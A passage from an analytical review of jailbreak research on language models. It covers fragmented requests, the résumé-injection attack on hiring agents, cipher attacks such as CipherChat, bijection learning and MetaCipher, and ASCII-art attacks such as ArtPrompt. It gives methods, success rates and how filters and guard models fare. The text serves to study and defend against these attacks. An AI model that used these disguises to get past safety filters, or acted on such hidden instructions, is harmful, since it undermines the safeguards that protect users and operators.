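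Li and colleagues tested DrAttack against three defences, each of which lowered its success rate only slightly. None of them rebuilt the request before judging it. A perplexity filter had little to detect because the fragments were ordinary English. A second defence deleted random parts of the prompt and rejected the prompt if the attack then failed. The third, OpenAI's moderation tool, checked the answers. It sorted text into 11 categories, such as violence and hate speech, so its failure is weak evidence that an output classifier trained to recognise harmful instructions would also fail.

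The model may also write out the hidden request itself. In one published response to a word search, an OpenAI model listed the hidden words, wrote out the full harmful request and then answered it. By contrast, in Wei and colleagues' example, restating a Base64 request in English led GPT-4 to refuse. An output classifier checking the word-search response would have received the request in plain English as well as the answer.

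An instruction is harder for a filter to reassemble when its pieces arrive separately. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an attack on AI agents that screen job applications, in which an applicant scatters fragments of an instruction through a résumé. Each fragment looks harmless, but when the agent combines or summarises the text, the fragments can form an instruction to give the applicant a good evaluation. The applicant wants to change the agent's verdict, not to get an answer that it would refuse to give, but the filter still has to check the combined text that the agent passes to the model, because no single fragment contains the instruction.

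## Ciphers, known and invented

A cipher disguises text by a rule that the reader can reverse. According to the Roman historian Suetonius, Julius Caesar wrote confidential letters by moving each letter three places along the alphabet. With that shift, "lemon" becomes "ohprq". ROT13 is the same cipher with a shift of 13, and GPT-4 often misread it when Wei and colleagues simply sent it requests in that form. Later researchers helped the model by explaining well-known ciphers in the prompt, and then began teaching models ciphers they had just made up.

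### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, built a system called CipherChat to test whether safety training in ordinary language carries over to ciphers. Its prompt gives the model the role of an expert who converses only in the cipher, explains how the cipher works, and shows a few enciphered exchanges in which an assistant gives unsafe answers. A program then enciphers the user's request and deciphers the reply. In the lemon case, the examples would show an assistant answering questions about lemons, and the request would read "Krz gr L ednh d ohprq fdnh?"

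CipherChat includes the role because, in early trials, the models tended to translate enciphered messages into English. The examples give the model practice in the cipher and show it an assistant that doesn't refuse. CipherChat puts all this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers, but not ordinary chatbot users, can write.

The researchers tested June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from a Chinese safety benchmark, which they also translated into English. They sampled 199 questions on each of 11 topics. The table shows the results for English questions about crime. Human raters judged whether 50 replies in each form were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the question. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify replies to the full set of questions as safe or unsafe. In a check on crime questions, its labels matched human ones 96.3% of the time on average.

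| Form of the conversation | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English with unsafe examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet, "ovnlm") | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar ("ohprq") | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes ("108 101 109 111 110") | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
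| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

ASCII, which computers use to store letters as numbers, was the only real code that GPT-3.5 could use, and about half its replies still made no sense. GPT-4 could hold a conversation in three of the four codes, and most of its answers to crime questions in those three were unsafe.

A model can read a code and still behave safely. In a smaller test of other models by Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII codes 96% of the time, and none was unsafe. This result complicates their conclusion that more powerful models are less safe in cipher.

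"Unsafe" replies here also include more than useful help with a crime. Many of the benchmark's questions are innocent, such as whether long phone use harms the eyes, and one published unsafe reply to that question is an insult. On some topics, including insults and mental health, nearly all of GPT-4's replies were unsafe. The model may partly have been copying the tone of its examples.

### SelfCipher and the effect of the examples

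SelfCipher, the last row of the table, uses no cipher. Its prompt describes the model as an expert in a code and instructs it to converse in that code, but does not define it. The examples, the request and the reply are all in ordinary English. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the crime questions, nearly as many as with Caesar.

The researchers suggest that language models have their own "secret cipher", which the SelfCipher prompt brings out. They report that GPT-4 exchanged strings of letters, digits or symbols with the user after this prompt, but they do not show that the strings meant anything. A simpler explanation is that the prompt leads the model to respond as if ordinary rules of conversation do not apply. When the researchers replaced the name of the code with "English" and changed nothing else, the unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. In a single published trial, a nonsense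 word worked as well as the word "cipher", while "human language" produced a refusal.

If a pretend cipher does as well as a real one, it is fair to ask what the real ones contribute. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn, which gives a partial answer. These are GPT-4's unsafe rates on the English crime questions, with a dash where it produced hardly any valid replies:

| Disguise | Full prompt | No role instructions | No examples | Harmless examples |
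|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 55.3% | 60.8% | – | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 73.4% | 52.8% | – | 25.6% |
| ASCII codes | 68.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

With unsafe examples in the prompt and no role instructions, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the questions in plain English and to between 52.8% and 60.8% in the three real ciphers. The role instructions had a similar effect without any cipher, raising the rate from 1.0% to 70.9%. So with unsafe examples, either a cipher or the role instructions was enough to make most answers unsafe. Using both added 21 points for Caesar and 11 for ASCII codes, but lowered the rate for Morse code.

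The examples also mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the rate for ASCII codes dropped almost to that of plain English. The rates for Caesar and Morse code were still 25.6% and 39.7%, which are probably the best estimates of what a cipher achieves without harmful examples in the prompt. The role instructions were still present, but they alone can't explain these rates, because SelfCipher reached only 1.0% with the same kind of harmless examples.

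CipherChat's 73.4% figure therefore measures a combination of techniques, as Wei and colleagues' 94% for Base64 did. The cipher exploits mismatched generalization, while the role and the examples push the model to stay in character and continue a pattern, which is closer to competing objectives. SelfCipher relies only on the role and the examples. It is also the easiest version for an operator to filter, because neither the request nor the answer is encoded.

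### Teaching a model a new cipher

CipherChat used only well-known ciphers, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the method requires them. When they made up a cipher by pairing the letters of the alphabet at random, it did not work, even with more than ten examples. They concluded that models rely on what they learned about letter ciphers in pretraining.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) came to a similar view in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They gave five newer models text in nine ciphers, with a worked example of each cipher but no key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on Caesar, Atbash and Morse code, but no model scored above 0.12 on any of the other six. Those six include AES and RSA, modern encryption methods designed to be unreadable without the key, and the Vigenère cipher, which is far easier to read with the key. The test therefore measures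 how well models break codes. An attacker who wants an answer has no reason to withhold the key, so it matters more whether a model can follow a cipher that someone has just explained to it.

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that it often can. They designed two ciphers for the purpose. In word substitution, the prompt lists replacements for certain words, so a user might ask how to bake a piano cake and explain that "piano" stands for "lemon". In grid encoding, each letter becomes its position on a five-by-five board, so "lemon" is written "b3 e1 c3 e3 d3". The researchers call the grid novel, though it closely resembles the Polybius square, which the Greek historian described in the second century BC. They also used three uncommon encodings: spelling words backwards, turning letters upside down, and replacing each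 letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

In a first test on harmless sentences, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together decoded 44.7% of sentences in common codes such as Base64, 24.6% in uncommon ones and 16.3% in new ones. The figure for new codes includes words drawn in keyboard characters, which the models almost never decoded. Both models did worse when the hidden text was a string of random characters, which suggests that they partly guess at plausible English instead of applying the rule to every letter, though a good guess may be enough for an attacker.

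The researchers then enciphered 50 requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o mini judge the replies. The results for GPT-4o show how little decoding ability alone predicts:

| Cipher | Requests decoded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 24% |
| Grid encoding | 42% | 36% |
| Words spelled backwards | 94% | 40% |
| Word substitution | 98% | 40% |
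| Word substitution, then words spelled backwards | 92% | 78% |

GPT-4o could read Base64 perfectly, yet the attack seldom worked. Handa and colleagues believe that developers had by then extended safety training to well-known codes. The pattern fits that explanation, although they had no access to OpenAI's training data. Maskey and colleagues' results suggest the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It decoded 99% of harmless texts in Caesar cipher exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions, apparently because it declined many of the rest, even though the researchers had asked it only to decode them.

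Combining two ciphers nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o. It did not help on the other three models, none of which could reliably undo both layers. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, the best single cipher succeeded 66% of the time and the best combination 32%. The highest rate for any cipher was 88%, for word substitution on Llama 3.1 8B, but the baseline on that model was already 66%. The baseline requests were in plain English and, like the enciphered ones, included an added sentence meant to encourage an unsafe answer.

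Word substitution also leaves the sensitive words in the message. In the combination that reached 78%, the researchers spelled the request backwards but left the list of substitutions readable. The equivalent lemon prompt would still state in plain English that "piano" means "lemon", so even the crudest keyword filter would catch it. The attack defeats the model's own training to refuse, but it threatens only operators who rely on that training alone.

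In *CodeChameleon*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) supply the decoding rule as computer code. Their software rearranges the words of a request, adds a short Python function that would restore the order, and presents both as a programming task. The model works out the original request by reading the function, which is never run. Here too, the rearranged request still contains the word "lemon". The attack's success rate averaged 77.5% across seven models and reached 86.6% on a late-2023 version of GPT-4. Leaving out the decoding function lowered the success rate by between 30 and 47 points on three Llama 2 models.

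### Matching the cipher to the model

Yuan and colleagues had failed with random alphabets, which are much harder to learn than backwards spelling. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) succeeded with them in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping. Each letter gets a different replacement, so a program can always reverse the code. The attack software chooses a mapping at random, explains it to the model, demonstrates it with worked translations, then sends the request in the new code. It converts the reply back to English and has a small model correct the spelling mistakes.

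The method's main advance is that the attacker can adjust the cipher's difficulty. The software can change some or all of the letters, and it can replace them with other letters or with something harder to handle, such as groups of digits. An easy mapping might change two letters of "lemon" to give "remok". A harder one might change all five to give "xqvah", and a harder one still might give "41 07 88 23 60".

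If the cipher is too easy, the model reads the request and refuses, as it would in English. At moderate difficulty, the model can still follow the request but often fails to refuse it. A cipher that is too hard produces repetitive or meaningless text because the model can't use the code. In tests on smaller models, refusals fell towards zero as the difficulty increased, while the attack success rate rose and then fell as incoherent replies took over. The most effective difficulty differed between models, but an attacker can find it by trying a range of levels, without knowing anything about the model's internal workings.

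This probably explains much of the difference from CipherChat's failed experiment. Yuan and colleagues only asked models to learn a complete random alphabet, while Huang and colleagues could start from almost plain English. Huang and colleagues also had newer models and much longer prompts, typically 25,000 to 50,000 tokens.

They tested the attack on the 320 requests in the test set of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded for 86.3% of them. A request counted as a success if any of 20 attempts worked, each with a new random mapping. The researchers report that repeated attempts more than doubled the single-attempt rate on every model, so the rate for one attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below about 43%. For comparison, they ran 11 older encoding attacks, including Base64, Morse code and SelfCipher, and at least one of these worked for 20.9%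 of the requests. The smaller number of attempts hardly explains so wide a gap. The judging was stricter than in most of this literature, because people checked every reply that the automated judge had marked unsafe and threw out those that were vague, wrong or irrelevant.

Huang and colleagues argue that the attack gets stronger as models improve. In a test with 35 requests, they compared models from the same family and found that the more capable one had the higher peak success rate. Their main results are less consistent. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 64.1% of requests with GPT-4o mini and 59.1% with the more capable GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o faced slightly more attempts per request. It also succeeded slightly less often with Claude 3 Opus than with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. A more capable model can learn a harder cipher, and its answers can do more damage when the attack works,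 but it won't necessarily be jailbroken more often.

The researchers also dispute that mismatched generalization explains their results, and propose "computational overload" instead. Under this explanation, a model that must translate in both directions and compose an answer has less capacity left to detect that the request is harmful. In support, they show that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fall steadily as the cipher gets harder. This shows that the ciphers make tasks harder for the model, but the harder ciphers also look less like anything in safety training, so both explanations predict fewer refusals. A better test would pair a harmful request in plain English with an equally demanding but unrelated task. If refusals fell there too, overload would have much stronger support.

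Their test of filters bears on Wei and colleagues' call for safeguards as capable as the model. They protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second model that checked inputs and outputs and could see the whole conversation, including the part that taught the cipher. Without a guard, 73.8% of the HarmBench requests got an unsafe answer within six attempts. GPT-4o mini as a guard lowered this by 9 points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of the harmless requests. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked no harmless requests but lowered the success rate by just 10 points while tripling the computation, so matching the model's ability was not enough. These guards were general models following instructions, though, and a classifier trained on enciphered conversations might do better.

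### Trying one known cipher after another

Attackers may not need to invent a new cipher if they have enough existing ones. For *MetaCipher*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) assembled a pool of 21 ciphers, including Caesar, Morse code, Base64, anagrams and indirect clues, and they say they invented none of them. Their software enciphers only the words that reveal that a request is harmful, so the model has much less to decode. In the cake question, only "lemon" would be enciphered.

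When a MetaCipher attempt fails, a judge model classifies the failure. The target may have refused, misread the hidden word, or given an answer general enough to fit a harmless request. A misreading suggests that the cipher was too hard, whereas a refusal suggests that the target decoded the word. MetaCipher keeps a running score for each cipher against each model and type of request, and uses reinforcement learning to choose what to try next. Switching between ciphers of different difficulty has a similar effect to bijection learning, which adjusts the difficulty of one kind of cipher.

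These are its success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, after one, five and ten attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 62% | 86% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 65% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 55% | 60% |

The prompt surrounds the enciphered request with unrelated, innocent questions. When the researchers removed these questions, the success rate after ten attempts fell from 60% to 13% on Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose slightly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 68% to 72%. On Gemini, the padding accounted for most of the success, much as the role and the examples had in CipherChat. The researchers also tested the method without learning, choosing each new cipher at random. On HarmBench, this succeeded on 72.2% of requests to Falcon3 and 71.0% to InternLM2.5, another open model, compared with 83.0% and 77.8% for the full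 method, so much of the benefit comes from simply trying again with a different cipher.

In an extended version of the paper, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran each of the 21 ciphers once on each of 12 models, using all 520 AdvBench requests. Most ciphers succeeded less than 70% of the time. But different ciphers worked on different requests, and on every model without built-in reasoning, more than 93% of the requests succeeded with at least one cipher. The models tended to refuse the simplest ciphers and misread the most elaborate. Reasoning models generally resisted better, except for DeepSeek R1. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model tested, 45% of the requests still succeeded with at least one cipher. The researchers attribute the reasoning models' resistance to decoding the request before replying, the step that protected o1.

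MetaCipher's results suggest that developers have not fully dealt with the familiar codes. Handa and colleagues found Base64 and ROT13 fairly ineffective on GPT-4o in 2024, but MetaCipher's pool of such ciphers worked well on leading models in 2025. The results don't contradict each other, because the two attacks differ in several respects, including how much of the request they encipher. Together they suggest that a model can learn to refuse a fully encoded question without learning to refuse a plain one with a few coded words.

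### Why a list of known ciphers is not enough

Developers could still train against all 21 of MetaCipher's ciphers, and Yuan and colleagues recommend safety training on enciphered text. The Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts, so a developer could include every one. Random alphabets are another matter. The first letter of the alphabet can become any of 26 letters, the next any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives

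$$26! = 26\times 25\times 24\times\cdots\times 1\approx 4\times 10^{26}$$

possible alphabets. This counts only ciphers that exchange single letters for other letters, and leaves out digits, symbols, whole words and layers of several ciphers.

A keyword list can't usefully cover every encipherment of even one word. "Lemon" has five different letters, so a random substitution alphabet can turn it into any of 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 7,893,600 strings. A computer could store them all, but the list would then block every ordinary five-letter word with no repeated letter, including "bread", "house" and "money". Whether "bread" stands for "lemon" depends on the mapping, which can't be worked out from the string alone.

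In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) applies the same arithmetic to trained classifiers and argues that no developer could train one on harmful requests in every possible alphabet. The argument is conclusive against a list but weaker against a classifier, which doesn't need to see every case. A classifier trained on thousands of random alphabets might learn to read new ones, as the target models evidently do. It is uncertain whether it would learn this well enough, since Anthropic's exchange classifier often missed requests in some of Zhu and colleagues' elaborate ciphers.

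An attacker who invents a cipher also has to teach it to the model, so the key is somewhere in the conversation, whereas a Base64 message can arrive with no explanation. If an operator's software can find the mapping, it can decode the message with a few lines of code and pass the plain English to an ordinary filter. Huang and colleagues' guard models received the mapping but had to decode the text themselves, and the researchers did not try decoding it for them. Finding the mapping may be the difficult step, because an attacker can describe a cipher in prose, spread the description over several messages, or teach it through examples alone.

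Rivasseau suggests using a separate classifier to look for attempts to teach the model a private code, instead of looking for the harmful request. It would flag every such attempt, harmful or not. Puzzle fans and students of cryptography also set up private codes, so a flag would lead to something milder than a ban.

His experiments are the most recent evidence on how well such attacks work. He taught commercial models letter substitutions through the prompt alone and presents this as a new kind of attack, although Huang and colleagues had done much the same two years earlier. The attack succeeded every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded in 80% of attempts, but the answers contained little detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 usually refused, in cipher, when he asked directly, but complied in every attempt when he combined the cipher with an established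 jailbreak that approaches its goal over several messages. Each of these rates comes from only five samples. Three older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1, produced mostly gibberish. He takes this as a sign that the attack needs a powerful model, but bijection learning had worked on weaker models than these, so his ciphers may instead have been too hard for them.

All of these results depend on switching off the models' reasoning, which some companies let developers do. With reasoning on, the models wrote out the request in English before answering, as o1 did with the ROT13 request, and the attack failed. This fits mismatched generalization, but it fits Huang and colleagues' overload theory equally well, because reasoning also gives the model more computation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a developer tries to turn reasoning off, so Rivasseau expects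 it to resist the attack. Compulsory reasoning protects only the model, though. Messages to and from the user are still in cipher, so an attacker who finds another way to persuade the model can use the cipher to hide the conversation from a filter that can't decode it.

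## ASCII art

ASCII art is pictures made from keyboard characters. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in a jailbreak called ArtPrompt, which draws the sensitive word in characters and leaves the rest of the request in plain English. The drawn word is recognizable from the positions of the characters, and it matters little which characters they are, whereas in a cipher each character or group of characters stands for part of the word.

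This is an "N", the last letter of "lemon":

```
*   *
**  *
* * *
*  **
*   *
```

A person looking at an N drawn in asterisks sees two upright strokes and a diagonal, but a language model receives the rows as a single sequence of tokens, with a line break after each row. The tokenizer may merge several spaces or asterisks into one token, and the merges differ from row to row, so the sequence does not directly show which characters share a column. To find the diagonal, the model has to work out that the asterisks forming it move one column to the right in each row. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) compares the task to understanding ASCII art that someone is reading aloud.

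### How ArtPrompt hides a word

ArtPrompt first masks the words of a request one at a time, skipping words like "a" and "I". For example, "How do I bake a lemon cake?" becomes "How do I bake a … cake?" in one version and "How do I … a lemon cake?" in another. The attacker doesn't need to know which word triggers the refusal, because the software can prepare every version and send them all at once.

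An ordinary ASCII art generator then draws the masked word. The prompt contains the drawing, instructions for reading it letter by letter, and the request with a gap where the word belongs. It also includes an instruction not to say the word, much as Wei and colleagues' splitting attack included an instruction not to write out the reassembled request. The prompt is all text, so the attack works on models that can't accept images.

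Jiang and colleagues expected models to guess some words from the rest of the request without reading the drawing properly. For example, only one word fits "How do I make lemonade from fresh …?", while dozens could complete "How do I bake a … cake?"

### How well models read the drawings

The researchers built a benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge, to test how well models recognize ASCII art, separately from whether it jailbreaks them. One part has 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits in 234 fonts. The other has 8,000 drawings of strings of two to four characters in 10 fonts. GPT-4 did best on both parts but identified only 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the strings. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 identified between 10% and 14% of the single characters, and the smallest Llama 2 model identified 1%, worse than guessing. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions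 helped only a little.

The benchmark also gives partial credit for strings. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 54.39% on this measure but got only 0.01% of the strings entirely right. This can't be a strict position-by-position count, because even a model that misread only one character in every string would score 53.75%. The researchers may have accepted the right characters in the wrong order, so the score is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 could read half of each string.

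The averages also hide large differences between fonts. Jiang and colleagues chose the fonts that all the models read comparatively well for the attack.

### Attack results and defences

The researchers tested ArtPrompt on 50 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the results when the software could use several fonts. The "not refused" column counts responses without typical refusal phrases, and the last three columns give the success rate with each defence in place.

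| Model | Not refused | Success rate | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 78% | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 76% | 76% | 52% | 86% |
| Claude 2 | 60% | 52% | 50% | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 32% | 28% | 36% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 20% | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 84% | 52% | 50% | 39% | 52% |

The same requests in plain English succeeded 1% of the time on average. With only its most effective font, ArtPrompt averaged 36%, which means much of the 52% came from having several fonts to try. The next best attack, PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, averaged 28%. But two other attacks did better than ArtPrompt on Llama 2, and DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested stories, succeeded on one more request than ArtPrompt on Gemini.

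GPT-4 refused 2% of the requests but gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 32%. It may have often misread the hidden word and answered a different question, although vague or cautious answers would produce the same numbers.

A perplexity filter had almost no effect on the ASCII art attack. The filter used the small model GPT-2 and the same kind of threshold as Jain and colleagues' filter. ASCII art probably passes because long runs of the same symbol are easy to predict, and because the ordinary English around the drawing lowers the average perplexity further.

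The most effective defense was paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote each prompt before the target model received it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewriting disturbs the layout of the drawing. However, most of the improvement was on Claude 2 and Gemini, and the attack became more successful on GPT-4 and Llama 2. The rewrite may have left the drawing readable to those two models, or they may not have needed the drawing.

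Retokenization skips a random fifth of the tokenizer's merges, which breaks the prompt into smaller pieces. It left the average attack success rate across models unchanged but raised GPT-4's from 32% to 56%. The researchers suspect that the added spaces acted as a new font that was less likely to trigger a refusal. Breaking up merged runs of characters might also have made the columns easier to follow, but the experiment did not test this.

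### Does the attack need poor reading or good reading?

Jiang and colleagues attribute ArtPrompt's success to models' poor recognition of ASCII art, whereas the Base64 and cipher studies suggest that such attacks work because models are becoming more capable. These explanations predict opposite results when the disguised text becomes harder or easier to read. The font and layout figures below are averages over the five models with several fonts, and the fine-tuning figures are for GPT-3.5 with one font.

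| Change | Prediction if poor reading drives success | Prediction if reading ability drives success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts that models read badly | More successes | Fewer successes | 52% fell to 38% |
| Letters stacked vertically, probably harder to read | More successes | Fewer successes | 52% fell to 31% |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to read ASCII art | Far fewer successes | More successes | 72% fell to 64% |

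The font and layout results suggest that the attack works because the model can read the drawings. The fine-tuning result appears to suggest that it works because the model reads them poorly, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that such training could reduce the vulnerability. They trained GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single-character drawings, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. But the number of maximally harmful answers fell only from 36 to 32 out of 50, which could easily be chance. If poor reading were the main reason the attack works, a sevenfold improvement in accuracy should have prevented many more of these answers. The test also measured reading of single characters, not whole words, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

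The explanations are easier to reconcile if each describes one of the two conditions that any hidden word must meet. Let *q* be the probability that the model recovers the hidden word, by reading or guessing, and *r* the probability that it refuses once it has done so. Then, roughly,

$$P(\text{success})\approx q\,(1-r)$$

The attacker needs a high *q* and a low *r*. Learning to read ASCII art raises *q*, but it may also raise *r* if the model learns to treat a drawn word like a written one. The small change after fine-tuning is consistent with two effects that nearly cancel out, but also with no effect.

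A model may guess a word drawn in ASCII art from the rest of the request, without reading every letter. In a published example, GPT-4 correctly spelled out "counterfeit" from a request about making and distributing some kind of money. If it had read each of the eleven letters separately at its benchmark rate of about one in four, it would have got them all right about once in four million attempts. The font was probably easier than average, and few words fit the gap in the request. GPT-4 also wrote the word in its reply, against the prompt's instructions, and still answered the request.

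### Testing the model's eyesight first

If an attack depends on the target model reading a drawing, it can help to test beforehand what the model reads best. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack into a harmless reading test and then a single harmful request.

The reading test uses 200 random strings of four to ten letters. The researchers drew them in 20 fonts, horizontally and vertically, and gave the model several kinds of help, such as revealing one letter. They counted exact matches and measured near misses with a modified Levenshtein distance. This distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's answer, divided by twice the length of the true string. Reading "lemon" as "lenon" takes one correction, so the distance is 1/10.

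Performance varied widely between fonts. Llama 3 8B read 64.5% of the strings exactly in its best font and none in some others. The strings were random, so the model could not have guessed them from context. Revealing one letter raised the best score to 73.5%, and for the best fonts such hints generally worked better than step-by-step instructions or worked examples. A small model can therefore read ASCII art quite well in a font that suits it, which is hard to see from the low averages in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark.

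In the attack, GPT-4o mini ranks the words in a request by how likely they are to trigger a refusal. The software then draws the top two words as ASCII art in the target model's best font. Yang and colleagues used 160 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, and again counted a response as a success only if it received the highest harm score. The table gives results for the better of two ArtPerception versions, which use different measures to choose the font and hint.

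| Model | Plain request | ArtPrompt | ArtPerception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0% | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3% | 11.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

ArtPerception shows a large gain over ArtPrompt only on Llama 3, and the model's better reading of the drawings accounts for the smaller part of that gain. Without GPT-4o mini to choose the words, ArtPerception succeeded on 16.25% of the requests to Llama 3. Mistral answered the plain requests practically as often as those with drawings.

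ArtPerception sends one harmful message per request, whereas ArtPrompt may send up to 150 by Yang and colleagues' count. Their count leaves out ArtPerception's reading test, which would take about 48,000 queries per model if it covered every combination of font, layout and help. Those queries are harmless, though, and the attacker runs the test only once per model.

The attacker may not need to test every target. The researchers took the settings that suited Llama 3 and used them on three commercial models, where the attack succeeded on 61.25% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 41.25% to GPT-4o and 25% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They give no rates for plain requests to these models, so it is unclear how much the drawings contributed.

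Separate safety classifiers were generally the strongest of the five defences tested. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety lowered the attack's success rate to 36.25% on DeepSeek-V3, 25% on GPT-4o and 10% on Claude. Meta's Llama Guard did about as well on DeepSeek-V3 and Claude but reduced GPT-4o's rate only to 36.88%. Paraphrasing again had mixed results and slightly increased the success rate on Llama 3.

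Yang and colleagues also tested whether attacks succeed more often when the model reads the ASCII art more accurately. Across eight combinations of font, layout and help on Llama 3, reading accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the success rate and 0.80 with the average harm score. Its correlation with how often the model answered was only 0.42 and not statistically significant. This would be expected if reading mainly affects *q*, whether the model finds the right word, and has less effect on *r*, whether it refuses. But eight combinations on one model are not much evidence, and the refusal counts are not wholly reliable. For plain requests to Mistral, the reported rate of maximally harmful answers (45%) is higher than the rate of answers of any kind (34%), which should include them.

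### Is the drawing necessary?

In *The TIP of the Iceberg* (ACL 2025), Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi reject the explanation that ArtPrompt works because models read ASCII art poorly. They point out that ArtPrompt gives the model detailed instructions for decoding the drawing, which would be pointless if the attack relied on the model failing to decode it. In their view, ArtPrompt is a "Task-in-Prompt" attack, in which the model recovers a forbidden word by solving a small task. The task can also be a cipher, a riddle or a short piece of code.

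Researchers used JailbreakBench to compare several ways of hiding a harmful word, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. ArtPrompt succeeded on 27% to 30% of the requests to GPT-4o and three Llama 3 models. Hiding the word in Python code succeeded on 74% to 91%, and Base64 on 45% to 73%. An attacker therefore doesn't need ASCII art, and it seems to be a rather poor choice, probably because it is harder for models to decode. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own attacks, since they selected the codes that had worked best in their earlier tests.

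ArtPrompt was also easier to detect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 83% of ArtPrompt's prompts but only 7% of prompts with Python code. A keyword filter caught neither. Without a flagging rate for harmless ASCII art, it is hard to tell whether Llama Guard detected the harmful requests or just the odd format.

To test whether a model reads the encoded word or guesses it, Berezin and colleagues propose, as future work, replacing the word with a random string. If the model still gave the harmful answer, it must have inferred the word from the rest of the request.

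More recent models remain vulnerable to some degree. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) used 342 requests and reports ArtPrompt success rates of 42% on GPT-5, 22% on GPT-4.1, 21% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the benchmark's 15 attacks, the average success rate was lower on GPT-5 (28%) than on GPT-4.1 (36%), but ArtPrompt and a cipher attack both worked better on GPT-5. This fits the idea that more capable models can be more vulnerable to attacks of this kind. It is also a poor result for safe-completion training, which should make disguising a question less useful. The exact rates are uncertain because, in the benchmark's own tests, different judges often disagreed about what counts as a success.

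### From characters to pixels

An attacker can also screenshot an ASCII drawing and send it to a vision-language model (VLM) as an image. The vision encoder then receives the layout directly, without a tokenizer breaking up the columns.

In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) compared how well models recognise ASCII art as text and as images. They collected 3,526 harmless drawings by human artists, of things such as animals and buildings, and asked models to choose the right label from four. GPT-5 scored 55.90% with text and 87.81% with images, while GPT-4o scored 43.40% and 82.62%. People scored about 98%. When GPT-5 received both forms at once, it scored 86.40%, slightly less than with the image alone.

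Models cannot read all ASCII art, even when they receive it as an image. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested ASCII art as a way of telling people from bots, using random strings of 7 to 15 characters in more than 50 fonts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read none of the strings exactly when given them as text, and hardly any when given images. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, and its answers were 55% similar to the correct strings with images and 39% with text. The strings were longer than most in the jailbreak studies, and Chong did not choose fonts to suit each model.

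ASCII art sent as an image is also a problem for moderation, and *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) examines how well vision-language models (VLMs) detect harmful words in it. But an attacker who can send an image has little reason to draw letters with asterisks, because a VLM can read ordinary printed words.

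## Requests written inside images

A user can send "lemon" as ordinary print in an image by typing the word in large letters, taking a screenshot and attaching it to the question "How do I bake a cake with this?"

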